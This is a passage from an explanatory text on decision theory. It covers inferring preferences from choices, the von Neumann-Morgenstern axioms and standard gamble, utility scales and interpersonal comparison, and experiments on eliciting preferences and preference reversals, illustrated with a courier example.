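An agent with an index of 1 might still have saved money by planning. In an example from Polisson and Quah, a consumer buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. She spends 10 in total, but would have spent 8 if she had bought the larger bundle when prices were low and the smaller one when they were high. Her purchases still satisfy GARP, and Polisson and Quah think this is right, because the second purchase might have been food for a festival. The index compares what the agent spent on each occasion with the least she could have spent to do as well on that occasion. It does not assess her choice of how well to do on each.

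A low index can also have explanations other than waste. Polisson and Quah mention a more psychological one, that the consumer cannot distinguish between similar bundles. This probably doesn't explain our courier's choices, since the courier can presumably tell tea from coffee, but the courier may have changed its mind overnight or had a reason to want coffee on Monday.

### What one choice leaves open

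In the purchases above, the observer could infer a strict preference because the prices differed. The observer can infer less from a choice between two free options. Suppose the woman from Germany who had no view about Nebraska and Wyoming wins a free move to either state and picks Nebraska. Her choice is consistent with preferring Nebraska, being indifferent, or having no ranking.

Philosophers try to separate these cases by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose the prize now includes an extra 100 dollars if she moves to Wyoming, and she prefers Wyoming with the money to Wyoming without it. If she was indifferent between the two states, she should now choose Wyoming, since anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If she still picks Nebraska, she was not indifferent, but she may prefer Nebraska by more than 100 dollars' worth or have no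 ranking. To tell which, the observer needs to know what she would do if she faced each choice many times.

| Her attitude | Nebraska or Wyoming | Nebraska or Wyoming plus $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers Nebraska by more than $100 | Always Nebraska | Always Nebraska |
| Prefers Nebraska by less than $100 | Always Nebraska | Always Wyoming |
| Indifferent | Sometimes either | Always Wyoming |
| No ranking | Sometimes either | Sometimes either |

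If she goes either way in both choices, as in the last row, no stable, complete and transitive ranking fits what she does, provided that she never chooses an option she ranks below the alternative. An observer who doubts that condition can say that she has a ranking but makes mistakes, or that she changes her mind from one occasion to the next.

If the observer sees her choose only once from each menu, a switch from Nebraska to Wyoming could reflect either indifference or a slight preference for Nebraska. A smaller bonus would detect a smaller preference, but no bonus is small enough to rule out every preference, and at some point the bonus will be too small for her to notice.

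The test can also give the wrong answer when someone cannot detect small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup, which has no sugar, to the last. Somewhere in the series there must be two neighbouring cups such that she prefers unsweetened coffee to the sweeter one but not to the other. If we replace the sweeter cup with unsweetened coffee, we improve it by her lights, yet she does not prefer the replacement to the other neighbour. The test therefore wrongly implies that she was not indifferent between the neighbours, because it assumes that indifference is transitive and hers is not.

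The test also cannot show why a ranking is missing. The encyclopedia distinguishes gaps that the agent could fill in only one way, for instance by thinking harder about what she already wants, from those she could fill in several ways and those she cannot fill at all. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, however long she thinks about it, while the woman choosing between Nebraska and Wyoming may only need to read about the two states. Until she does, both may choose in the same erratic way.

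### When the menu changes the option

All these inferences assume that an option stays the same when it appears on a different menu. Sen constructed cases in which it doesn't. In one, a dinner guest would like the last apple in the basket but takes nothing out of politeness. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. So she chooses taking nothing over taking the apple when those are the only options, but reverses that choice when the menu also includes another apple. These choices violate the weak axiom, applied to menus instead of budgets, although there is nothing odd about her behaviour.

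In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She would learn something about her host from the extra option, which would change her beliefs about what tea there would be like. In the apple case, the second apple changes what the guest would be doing by taking the first, namely whether she would be leaving the others without one, but she learns nothing new about the first apple itself.

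The usual solution is to describe the options more fully. The guest prefers taking nothing to taking "the last apple", but prefers taking "an apple when there is another" to taking nothing. These preferences are consistent, and they predict what she will do at other dinners. But the observer needs to know something about table manners to find the right description, which supports Sen's claim that we cannot judge consistency from choices alone.

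Redescribing options without limit can make any behaviour consistent, as with the courier's circular preferences between delivery dates. If we describe every drink by the day on which the first courier could buy it, "coffee on Monday" and "coffee on Tuesday" become different options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so no contradiction can arise, and the courier's index rises from 0.5 to 1. Anyone's index would be 1 under this description. But the ranking is useless for prediction, because Wednesday's menu contains only options that the courier has never faced.

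Broome proposes limiting this by distinguishing two outcomes only if a preference between them could be rational. Wanting to leave the last apple for someone else is reasonable, so "the last apple" counts as a separate option. Preferring coffee on Monday to coffee on Tuesday, when the days differ in nothing else that matters, is unreasonable, so "coffee" stays one option and the courier's choices stay inconsistent. The observer therefore needs a view about which preferences are rational before deciding whether the agent's choices are consistent. Someone who follows Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational in itself would have to accept every distinction, and the axioms would again rule out no pattern of choice.

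Other philosophers base the limit on what motivates the agent, and Beck describes proposals of this kind by James Dreier and Roberto Fumagalli. On Fumagalli's version, a factor belongs in the description of an option if we can show that the agent's preferences track it. We then don't have to judge what the guest ought to care about, but we need to know something about her preferences before we can infer them from her choices. We might learn this by asking her, or by watching what she does with the last piece of cake.

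### Choices and beliefs

Hausman objects that choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. A courier may take the valley road only because of a false belief that the pass is closed. An agent can also misunderstand what it is choosing. Beck repeats Thoma's example, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about her. Hausman argues that if preferences were just choices, we could learn them from choices alone, but we also need to know what the agent believes.

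Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the observer needs the agent's beliefs only to describe the options. Sam thought the wasabi was avocado cream, so her choice should be described as avocado cream over going without. Under that description, it is a good guide to what she will do next. The courier who thinks the pass is closed did not choose the valley over an open mountain road, because it believed there was no such option. Thoma holds that once the observer describes the options as the agent sees them, we can still treat a preference as a pattern of choices between them, though whether we should is a separate dispute.

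Beck quotes two conditions that Thoma sets on these descriptions. A description must be consistent with the agent's beliefs about the nature and consequences of its actions, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature the agent perceives in the situation that affects its choices, meaning that in some situations the agent would choose differently if it believed the feature was absent. The dinner guest would take the apple if she believed there was another, so the description must include the fact that it is the last one.

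The second condition also limits redescription, but differently from Broome's. An option's description includes the day of the week only if the day affects what the courier would choose. If the courier superstitiously avoids coffee on Tuesdays, the description includes the day, whereas Broome would leave it out if he thought the superstition irrational. Thoma's condition therefore preserves more of the information we need for prediction, but more behaviour also counts as consistent under it.

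Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If the courier switched drinks for that reason, adding "before a meeting" to the description removes the contradiction. If the courier instead buys the more expensive drink each day, taking a high price as a sign of quality, adding the price removes it too. An index of 0.5 is therefore evidence of waste only if the observer has already ruled out such explanations. Under Thoma's conditions, an agent is inconsistent only if its choices vary while everything it perceives that matters to those choices stays the same. She accepts something close to this. She writes that the theory applies to any agent that responds consistently to what it believes or registers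 about its surroundings, and notes that researchers have applied it to rats and pigeons.

Beck objects that Thoma has not explained why some perceived features belong in the description and others do not. The obvious explanation is that the agent's preferences depend on the first sort, but Beck argues that Thoma's rule would then pick out the same features as Fumagalli's and rely on the same information about what motivates the agent. The two rules probably do pick out the same features, but it does not follow that an observer needs the same information to apply them. We could find out whether "last" matters to the dinner guest by letting her believe on some evenings that there are more apples in the kitchen and on others that there are not, and watching what she takes. We would learn which of her beliefs affect her choice without learning whether she is being polite or is afraid of what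 the host will think.

A harder problem for Thoma is how the observer learns what the agent believes. Hausman points out that once beliefs determine the options, we can no longer see from someone's behaviour which options she chose between. Two couriers may take the same valley road, one because it likes the valley and the other because it thinks the mountain road is closed. On Thoma's account, they have chosen from different menus. We could infer the second courier's belief from its choice if we already knew it preferred the mountain road, but that preference is what we were trying to infer. We need other evidence, such as a road sign that only one of them passed or their answers when we ask.

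## Turning a preference ranking into utilities

We can infer little about a courier's preferences from its choice of road if we don't know what it believes about the pass. Gambles with known odds largely avoid this problem. Suppose the dispatcher puts seven white balls and three black ones in a bag and lets the courier draw one. White means delivery today and black means no delivery. If the courier accepts that each ball is equally likely to be drawn, its credence in white is 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used such lotteries to derive utilities from preferences. When nobody supplies the probabilities, we must derive the credences as well, which takes a different theorem.

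### What a ranking of outcomes preserves

An ordinal utility function u reproduces a ranking of options without lotteries:

u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≽ B

For a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. One such function assigns each option the number of options the agent ranks no higher than it, counting the option itself. It gives the courier's outcomes 3 for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for never.

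Only the order of these numbers matters, so any increasing transformation, meaning one that preserves their order, gives an equally good function. Squaring them gives 9, 4 and 1, which changes the gaps but not the order.

This becomes a problem when we average the numbers. Suppose the courier can choose either certain delivery tomorrow or a coin toss between delivery today and no delivery at all.

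| Today, tomorrow, never | Average for the coin toss | Number for tomorrow | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 9, 4, 1 | 5 | 4 | Coin toss |
| 4, 3, 1 | 2.5 | 3 | Tomorrow |

All three lists fit the same ranking of outcomes. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, known as ordinalists, held that choices reveal only such a ranking. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this threatened expected utility theory because, if the ordinalists were right, which act has the highest expected utility would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

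### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B can be outcomes or further lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to an agent whose preferences between all such lotteries meet the following conditions, given here in a common modern form. The first two are familiar from rankings of outcomes and now apply to lotteries as well:

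- **Completeness:** the courier must be able to compare delivery tomorrow with every possible chance of delivery today.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences between lotteries must not form a cycle.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p strictly between 0 and 1. Some gamble between the better and the worse option must be exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- **Independence:** for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of the same thing to both sides must not change the agent's preference.
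- **Reduction:** the agent is indifferent between two lotteries that yield the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, however many draws each one takes.

Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Many people say they would not accept any probability of death for 10 dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill. A courier violates continuity if it prefers delivering a parcel today to delivering it tomorrow, but would not accept any chance of never delivering it in order to deliver today. Expected utility cannot represent this courier's preferences. If delivering tomorrow has a lower utility than delivering today, a small enough risk of never delivering must be worth taking, however low we set the utility of never delivering.

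Independence relies on the outcomes of a lottery being mutually exclusive. Milk may improve tea when you drink them together, but a chance of milk cannot improve a chance of tea in that way, because you will get only one of them. Suppose a coin decides whether our courier or a colleague takes the parcel. If our courier prefers to deliver today rather than tomorrow when the job is its own, it should also prefer the plan "today if heads, colleague if tails" to "tomorrow if heads, colleague if tails", because the two plans differ only if the coin lands heads.

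Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state this condition explicitly. Their notation assumed it by using a single symbol for all options an agent is indifferent between, which allowed one to replace another inside a lottery. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995), the lack of an explicit statement caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

### The standard gamble

The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes reproduces them through expected utility. We can prove that such a function exists by measuring it, using a procedure called the standard gamble:

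1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. For any other outcome X, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between X for certain and a lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.
3. Set u(X) = p.

Our courier is indifferent between delivery tomorrow for certain and a 0.7 chance of today with a 0.3 chance of never, so u(tomorrow) = 0.7. In earlier examples we assumed a value for tomorrow, usually 0.6, but now we can find it.

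Finding the point of indifference takes several choices. If the courier prefers tomorrow to a 0.5 chance of today, but prefers a 0.75 chance of today to tomorrow, its utility for tomorrow is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the dispatcher can next try the probability halfway between them. Starting from the full range from 0 to 1, ten such choices narrow the utility to an interval less than 0.001 wide. Choices alone never give an exact number, so 0.7 is an estimate unless we also trust the courier's report that it is indifferent.

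A lottery with a 0.2 chance of today, a 0.5 chance of tomorrow and a 0.3 chance of never shows why these numbers predict preferences between all lotteries. Independence implies that the courier does not mind if we replace "tomorrow" with the gamble it ranks equally. Reduction implies that it cares only about the overall probabilities, which are now 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 for today and 0.45 for never. The 0.55 chance of today equals the expected utility of the original lottery. We can convert every lottery into such a gamble, and independence implies that the courier prefers the gamble with the higher chance of today. It therefore ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

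Outcomes can also lie outside the original range. Suppose the courier could deliver within the hour, which it prefers to delivering later today. If it is indifferent between delivering later today for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of delivering within the hour and a 0.2 chance of never delivering, then 0.8 × u(within the hour) = 1, so delivering within the hour has a utility of 1.25. Now suppose that losing the customer's whole account is worse than never delivering. If the courier is indifferent between never delivering and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of delivering later today and a 0.8 chance of losing the account, then 0.2 + 0.8 × u(losing the account) = 0, so losing the account has a utility of −0.25.

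According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, we can assume expected utility while measuring utility without circularity, because we are applying the principle backwards, from preferences to utilities, much as we infer any quantity we cannot observe from its effects. The method can also fail, since an agent that violates the axioms may have no utility function to find. When it succeeds, one number per outcome captures an agent's preferences between uncountably many lotteries, as *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) stresses. Two of the courier's three utilities are set by convention, so we only had to measure the third, 0.7.

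### A prediction and a refutation

Suppose the dispatcher now offers the courier two new lotteries:

| | Today | Tomorrow | Never | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery S | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Lottery T | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The courier should choose T. If it consistently chooses S, expected utility theory is wrong about it, and we can't fix this by changing the utility of tomorrow, because the earlier indifference set that at 0.7. If we mix each side of that indifference half and half with "never", independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good. A 0.5 chance of tomorrow should then be as good as a 0.35 chance of today, which is worse than a 0.4 chance. A courier that chooses S therefore violates independence, provided it accepts reduction, has transitive preferences and prefers a higher chance of today.

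People often violate independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices. In the encyclopedia's version, the organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also prefer L3 to L4. If they maximised expected utility, the first preference would imply

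0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

and the second would imply the reverse. No utility function for money can satisfy both. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so independence requires people to ignore it. Without it, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4.

People who choose this way often explain that in the first pair they would be giving up a certain 2,400 dollars and might end up with nothing. If that disappointment matters to them, we could remove the contradiction by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain prize" as a different outcome from "nothing". But we would again need a limit on redescribing outcomes, as we did when the choice of an apple depended on how many were in the basket. Without one, we could explain away lottery S too.

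### What the numbers leave open

Setting "today" to 1 and "never" to 0 was arbitrary. We could use 30 and 10 instead, in which case tomorrow would have to be seven tenths of the way up, at 24. In general, if u reproduces an agent's preferences through expected utility, so does

v(X) = a · u(X) + b, for any a above 0 and any b

and every other such function has this form. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive linear transformation. Squaring the utilities of the three outcomes no longer works, because tomorrow would fall to 0.49 and the courier should then prefer a 0.6 chance of today to tomorrow, which it does not.

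Temperature scales work the same way. Both the zero and the size of a degree are conventional, so 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The ratio between two temperatures depends on which of these scales is used, so 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10. The same reasoning rules out several tempting claims about utilities.

Absolute levels of utility have no meaning. A utility of 0 for never delivering does not show that the courier regards it as neutral. Ratios of utilities have no meaning either. Delivery today has about 1.43 times the utility of delivery tomorrow on the scale from 0 to 1, but only 1.25 times on the scale from 10 to 30. The ratio between differences in utility stays the same. On both scales, the step from tomorrow to today is three sevenths as large as the step from never to tomorrow (0.3 to 0.7, and 6 to 14).

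We also cannot compare utilities between agents. Suppose a second courier has utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 for its own deliveries today, tomorrow and never, and the dispatcher has one van free today. Adding utilities favours the second courier, because giving it the van yields 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, while giving it to the first yields 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. But multiplying the first courier's utilities by 10 represents its preferences equally well, and the totals then become 8 and 10.4, which favours the first courier. Setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 would determine who gets the van, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Two people can have identical preferences between holidays and lotteries over holidays even though one would be delighted with the best destination and the other finds it only the least bad.

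### Strength of desire and attitude to risk

A cautious courier may accept delivery tomorrow because it dislikes gambling on "never", so its utility of 0.7 for delivery tomorrow doesn't necessarily mean that this outcome gives it 70 per cent of what it wants.

| | Strength of desire for tomorrow (never = 0, today = 1) | How it values a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Steady courier | 0.7 | Average strength of desire |
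| Cautious courier | 0.49 | Average of the square roots of strength of desire |

The cautious courier values tomorrow at √0.49 = 0.7 and a 0.7 chance of today at 0.7 × √1 = 0.7. Like the steady courier, it is indifferent between the two, and both couriers make the same choices between all lotteries over these outcomes. The standard gamble gives both a utility of 0.7 for tomorrow. Thoma notes that theorists often use the ratios between utility differences to measure aversion to risk. One might otherwise take the same ratios to measure how much more an agent wants one thing than another.

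Philosophers and economists have argued about whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measure well-being as part of a dispute over utilitarianism, which holds that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi assumed that what is better for each person, and what is better overall, both obey the expected utility axioms. He also assumed that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. He proved from these assumptions that overall good can be represented as the sum of individuals' utilities, if those utilities are suitably scaled. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that this sum is utilitarian only if the utilities measure well-being, which the axioms do not establish.

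Their objection depends on what counts as representing a preference. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves says that a function on lotteries represents a preference if it gives higher numbers to preferred lotteries. A function on outcomes "expectationally represents" the preference if the probability-weighted averages of its numbers are higher for preferred lotteries. Suppose we calculate the expected utility of every lottery open to the courier and then square the result. The order of the lotteries stays the same, so the squared numbers still represent the courier's preferences, but the number for a gamble is no longer the average of the numbers for its outcomes. Tomorrow now gets 0.49, the strength of desire we gave the cautious courier.

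The utilities are therefore unique up to a choice of zero and unit only if we insist on averaging. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark considers attempts to justify averaging. He grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denies that it gives a compelling normative reason to treat utility as more than ordinal. HET Website's *The Early Debates* stresses that preferences between lotteries come first in the theory and that the utilities of outcomes are derived from them. On this view, it would be a mistake to use the utilities to explain those preferences, because we have not measured the utilities separately.

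Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so he was entitled to choose the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that scale. Critics who say he measured the wrong thing assume that such a quantity was already defined. One could make the same argument about desire. If "how much the courier wants delivery tomorrow" had no exact meaning before we offered it lotteries, then there is no fact about whether it is really steady or cautious.

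This reply is weaker if we can measure strength of desire in another way. We might ask the courier which improvement matters more to it, from never to tomorrow or from tomorrow to today, or see how many coins it would pay for each. The mathematician Franz Alt published a method that doesn't use lotteries in 1936. If such methods agreed with one another and placed tomorrow at about 0.49, we would have good reason to call the courier cautious. But each method needs its own assumptions. The coin test, for example, assumes that the last coin the courier pays is worth as much to it as the first.

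Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the quantity that can legitimately be averaged. The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* calls it "decision utility" and distinguishes it from welfare. The figure of 0.7 is enough to predict which lotteries the courier will choose. We would also need evidence about the courier's attitude to risk to claim that, on a scale of how strongly it wants each outcome, delivery tomorrow is 70 per cent of the way from never to today.

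### Rankings with gaps

Completeness is perhaps the least realistic of the axioms. Suppose another courier prefers delivery tomorrow to any gamble whose chance of delivery today is 0.6 or less, and prefers the gamble when that chance is 0.8 or more. Between 0.6 and 0.8, it does not rank the two. No single utility for delivery tomorrow can represent these preferences, because any such utility implies indifference at one chance and a definite preference at every other.

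We can represent this courier with a set of utility functions instead. Each function gives 1 to today and 0 to never, and between them they give tomorrow every value from 0.6 to 0.8. The rule for reading preferences from the set is unanimity:

A ≽ B if and only if every function in the set gives A an expected utility at least as high as B's

Each function corresponds to one way the courier could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms. With a slightly stronger form of continuity, any preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms can be represented this way. A complete ranking is the special case in which all the functions give the same ranking.

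The set also explains how the courier responds to small improvements. The courier does not rank a 0.7 chance of delivery today against delivery tomorrow, because some functions in the set give tomorrow a utility below 0.7 and favour the gamble, while others give it a utility above 0.7 and favour tomorrow. Raising the chance to 0.72 improves the gamble but still leaves the two options unranked. The woman with no ranking of Nebraska and Wyoming responded to an extra 100 dollars in the same way, which showed that she was not indifferent.

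It is tempting to replace the set with a range of expected utilities for each lottery and compare the ranges, but this loses information:

| | Today | Tomorrow | Never | Range of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery V | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Lottery W | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.45 |

Every function in the set gives W exactly 0.05 more than V, so the courier prefers W even though the ranges overlap. We have to compare the lotteries one function at a time because the ranges alone don't show this preference.

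A range from 0.6 to 0.8 can also arise when the courier has a complete ranking but the dispatcher has only asked a few questions. In that case tomorrow has a single utility in that range, and further questions will narrow it down. If the courier has no ranking within the range, further questions won't reduce it to a single utility. The dispatcher may not notice this if it insists on an answer each time, because the courier will then have to pick something.

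## Eliciting preferences with prices and bets

If the dispatcher only asks the courier to compare delivery tomorrow with a gamble on delivery today, the courier loses nothing by answering carelessly. Economists therefore usually pay people according to their answers. This gives people a reason to think about the question, but also to lie if the payment is badly designed. For example, if the courier owns a ticket for a gamble and the dispatcher promises to buy it at whatever price the courier names, the courier will name far more than the ticket is worth to it.

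### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, proposed a way to remove this temptation:

1. The courier states the lowest price at which it would sell the ticket.
2. The dispatcher draws an offer at random.
3. If the offer is at least the stated price, the courier sells the ticket and receives the full offer. Otherwise it keeps the ticket and plays the gamble.

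The stated price affects whether the courier sells, but not how much it gets if it sells. Suppose the ticket is worth exactly 6 coins to the courier, and every whole-number offer from 1 to 10 coins is equally likely.

| Offer | Courier states 6 | Courier states 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Keeps the ticket | Keeps the ticket |
| 6 | Sells for 6 | Keeps a ticket worth 6 |
| 7 | Sells for 7 | Keeps a ticket worth 6 |
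| 8 to 10 | Sells at the offer | Sells at the offer |

Stating 8 never gets the courier a better deal, and it costs the courier a coin when the offer is 7. Stating 4 would lead the courier to sell a ticket worth 6 for an offer of 4 or 5. The courier's best answer is 6, the ticket's certainty equivalent, which is the sum the courier ranks equally with the gamble.

The penalty for a wrong answer is small. A courier that states 8 loses one coin in one draw out of ten, or a tenth of a coin on average. If working out the ticket's value is tiring, it may be reasonable for the courier to guess.

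This procedure elicits the sum of money that matches a given gamble, whereas the standard gamble elicits a probability. Suppose an expected utility maximiser prices an even chance of 10 coins or nothing at 4 coins. If 10 coins have a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, then 4 coins have a utility of 0.5. The dispatcher can next ask for the price of an even chance of 4 coins or nothing, which will have a utility of 0.25. But any error in the first price carries over into the second, and a courier that expects the second question may exaggerate its first price to get a better gamble.

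The table shows that stating 6 is at least as good as stating 8 whatever the offer is. We need the independence axiom to conclude that stating 6 is also better before the offer is drawn, as Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) point out in their version of the proof in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*.

### Price lists and random payment

In a multiple price list, people make a series of choices instead of stating a price. One list in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 2018) had 26 lines, each offering a choice between 3 dollars for certain and a chance of 4 dollars. The chance began at 100 per cent and fell by two percentage points a line. If someone chooses the gamble at 86 per cent and above but the certain 3 dollars at 84 per cent and below, their utility for 3 dollars is between 0.84 and 0.86, on a scale where nothing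 has utility 0 and 4 dollars has utility 1.

Experimenters usually pay for only one line, which they pick at random after the person has answered them all. If they paid for every line, she might take a risk on one because the others had already earned her some money. Paying for one line avoids this if she treats each line as though it were the only one, an assumption Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called isolation. An agent that satisfies independence and reduction will also answer each line honestly, even if it considers the whole list, because its other answers add the same chances of the same prizes whichever option it picks on this line.

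Someone who violates independence and does not isolate may answer differently. Suppose a woman prefers a certain 3 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 4 dollars, but prefers a 40 per cent chance of 4 dollars to a 50 per cent chance of 3 dollars. Freeman and colleagues use these preferences to illustrate the certainty effect, the extra attraction of a sure thing, which also appears in Allais's choices. An experimenter asks her to choose between the first two options and will toss a coin to decide whether she receives what she chose. Choosing the certain 3 dollars would then give her a 50 per cent chance of 3 dollars, while choosing the gamble would give her a 40 per cent chance of 4 dollars, which she prefers. She therefore chooses the gamble, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that she prefers it to a certain 3 dollars.

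Freeman and colleagues tested for this effect with 571 online workers. Among those who answered only one or two separate questions, 23 per cent chose an 80 per cent chance of 4 dollars over a certain 3 dollars, compared with 45 per cent among those who saw the same choice as a line in a list. The researchers then halved all the chances, so that neither option was certain. The shares were now 30 per cent with separate questions and 38 per cent with the list, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Both results fit the idea that the list takes away the certainty of the 3 dollars. Earlier experiments with a few separate questions mostly supported isolation, but isolation is a less safe assumption when people can see all the choices on one page.

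### Reversals between choices and prices

If choices and prices measure the same preferences, people should set a higher price on the gamble they would choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of gambles to make this fail. One gamble in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two gambles have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 and $3.94.

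Students first chose between the gambles in each pair and later priced each gamble separately.

| Design | Students | Of choices for the safe bet, long shot priced higher | Of choices for the long shot, safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

In the experiment with 173 students, the average selling price for a long shot was $3.56 above its average winnings, while prices for the safe bets were close to their average winnings. The students rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), whether or not they went on to reverse them, so they were not choosing at random between gambles they liked equally.

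For the 14 students who played for real, Lichtenstein and Slovic used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and explained at length why an honest price was best. Each student answered every question three times, with a reminder of the earlier answers before the last round, and only the last answers counted. The reversals remained, and Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

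Economists had reason to suspect that unpaid or careless answers caused preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) compared paid with unpaid participants. About 56 per cent of unpaid participants' choices of the safe bet led to a reversal, as did about 70 per cent of paid participants' choices. Payment clearly did not eliminate reversals, but this is weak evidence that it makes them more common, because the share depends partly on who chooses the safe bet.

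Random mistakes do not easily explain the results either. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which each student has one true preference, which is for the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes reports the opposite in the choice task, the pricing task or both. From the observed answers, they calculated p(1 − p) as 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. Since p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, no value of p fits the data exactly. But the model assumes that students make mistakes equally often whichever gamble they prefer, which may be wrong because students can overprice a gamble that pays up to 16 dollars by far more than one that pays at most 4.

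### Circular choices or wrong prices

Someone who chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot could have circular preferences among the two bets and money, or she could have a consistent ranking but state a price that doesn't match it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding a sum of cash between the two prices as an option. For example, she might price the safe bet at 4 dollars and the long shot at 7, then choose between 5 dollars in cash and each bet.

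| Cash or long shot | Cash or safe bet | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Her choices are circular |
| Cash | Cash | She priced the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She priced the safe bet too low |
| Cash | Safe bet | She made both pricing mistakes |

About a tenth of the preference reversals came from circular choices. Nearly two thirds occurred only because people priced the long shot too high.

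Loomes and colleagues looked for cycles directly by asking 200 people only for choices. One set of options was a 30 per cent chance of 18 pounds, a 60 per cent chance of 8 pounds and a certain 4 pounds. They predicted a cycle in which people choose the 60 per cent chance over the 30 per cent chance, the 4 pounds over the 60 per cent chance, and the 30 per cent chance over the 4 pounds. The prediction comes from regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what the other option would have given them, and large differences count disproportionately. The difference between 18 and 4 pounds therefore counts for more than the differences between 18 and 8 and between 8 and 4 combined.

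Of the 200 participants, 98 made at least one cycle in the predicted direction and none in the other, while 19 did the opposite. Random mistakes should have produced about as many of each, so some people's choices seem to be systematically circular even when nobody asks them for a price. This is compatible with the small share of circular choices that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found, because an experiment without prices cannot show how many reversals such cycles cause.

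### When an honest price is not the best one

The proof that people do best by stating an honest price assumes that their preferences satisfy the independence axiom. *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* (Karni and Safra 1987) showed that this assumption is essential. The pricing procedure used in many preference reversal experiments reveals a person's certainty equivalents if and only if their preferences fit expected utility theory.

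A person who names a price is in effect choosing a compound lottery, in which the draw gives her either a sum of money or the gamble. No particular sum is certain when she names her price, just as the 3 dollars were no longer certain once payment depended on a coin toss. If she puts extra value on certainty, she may therefore do best to name a price different from the sum she would accept outright.

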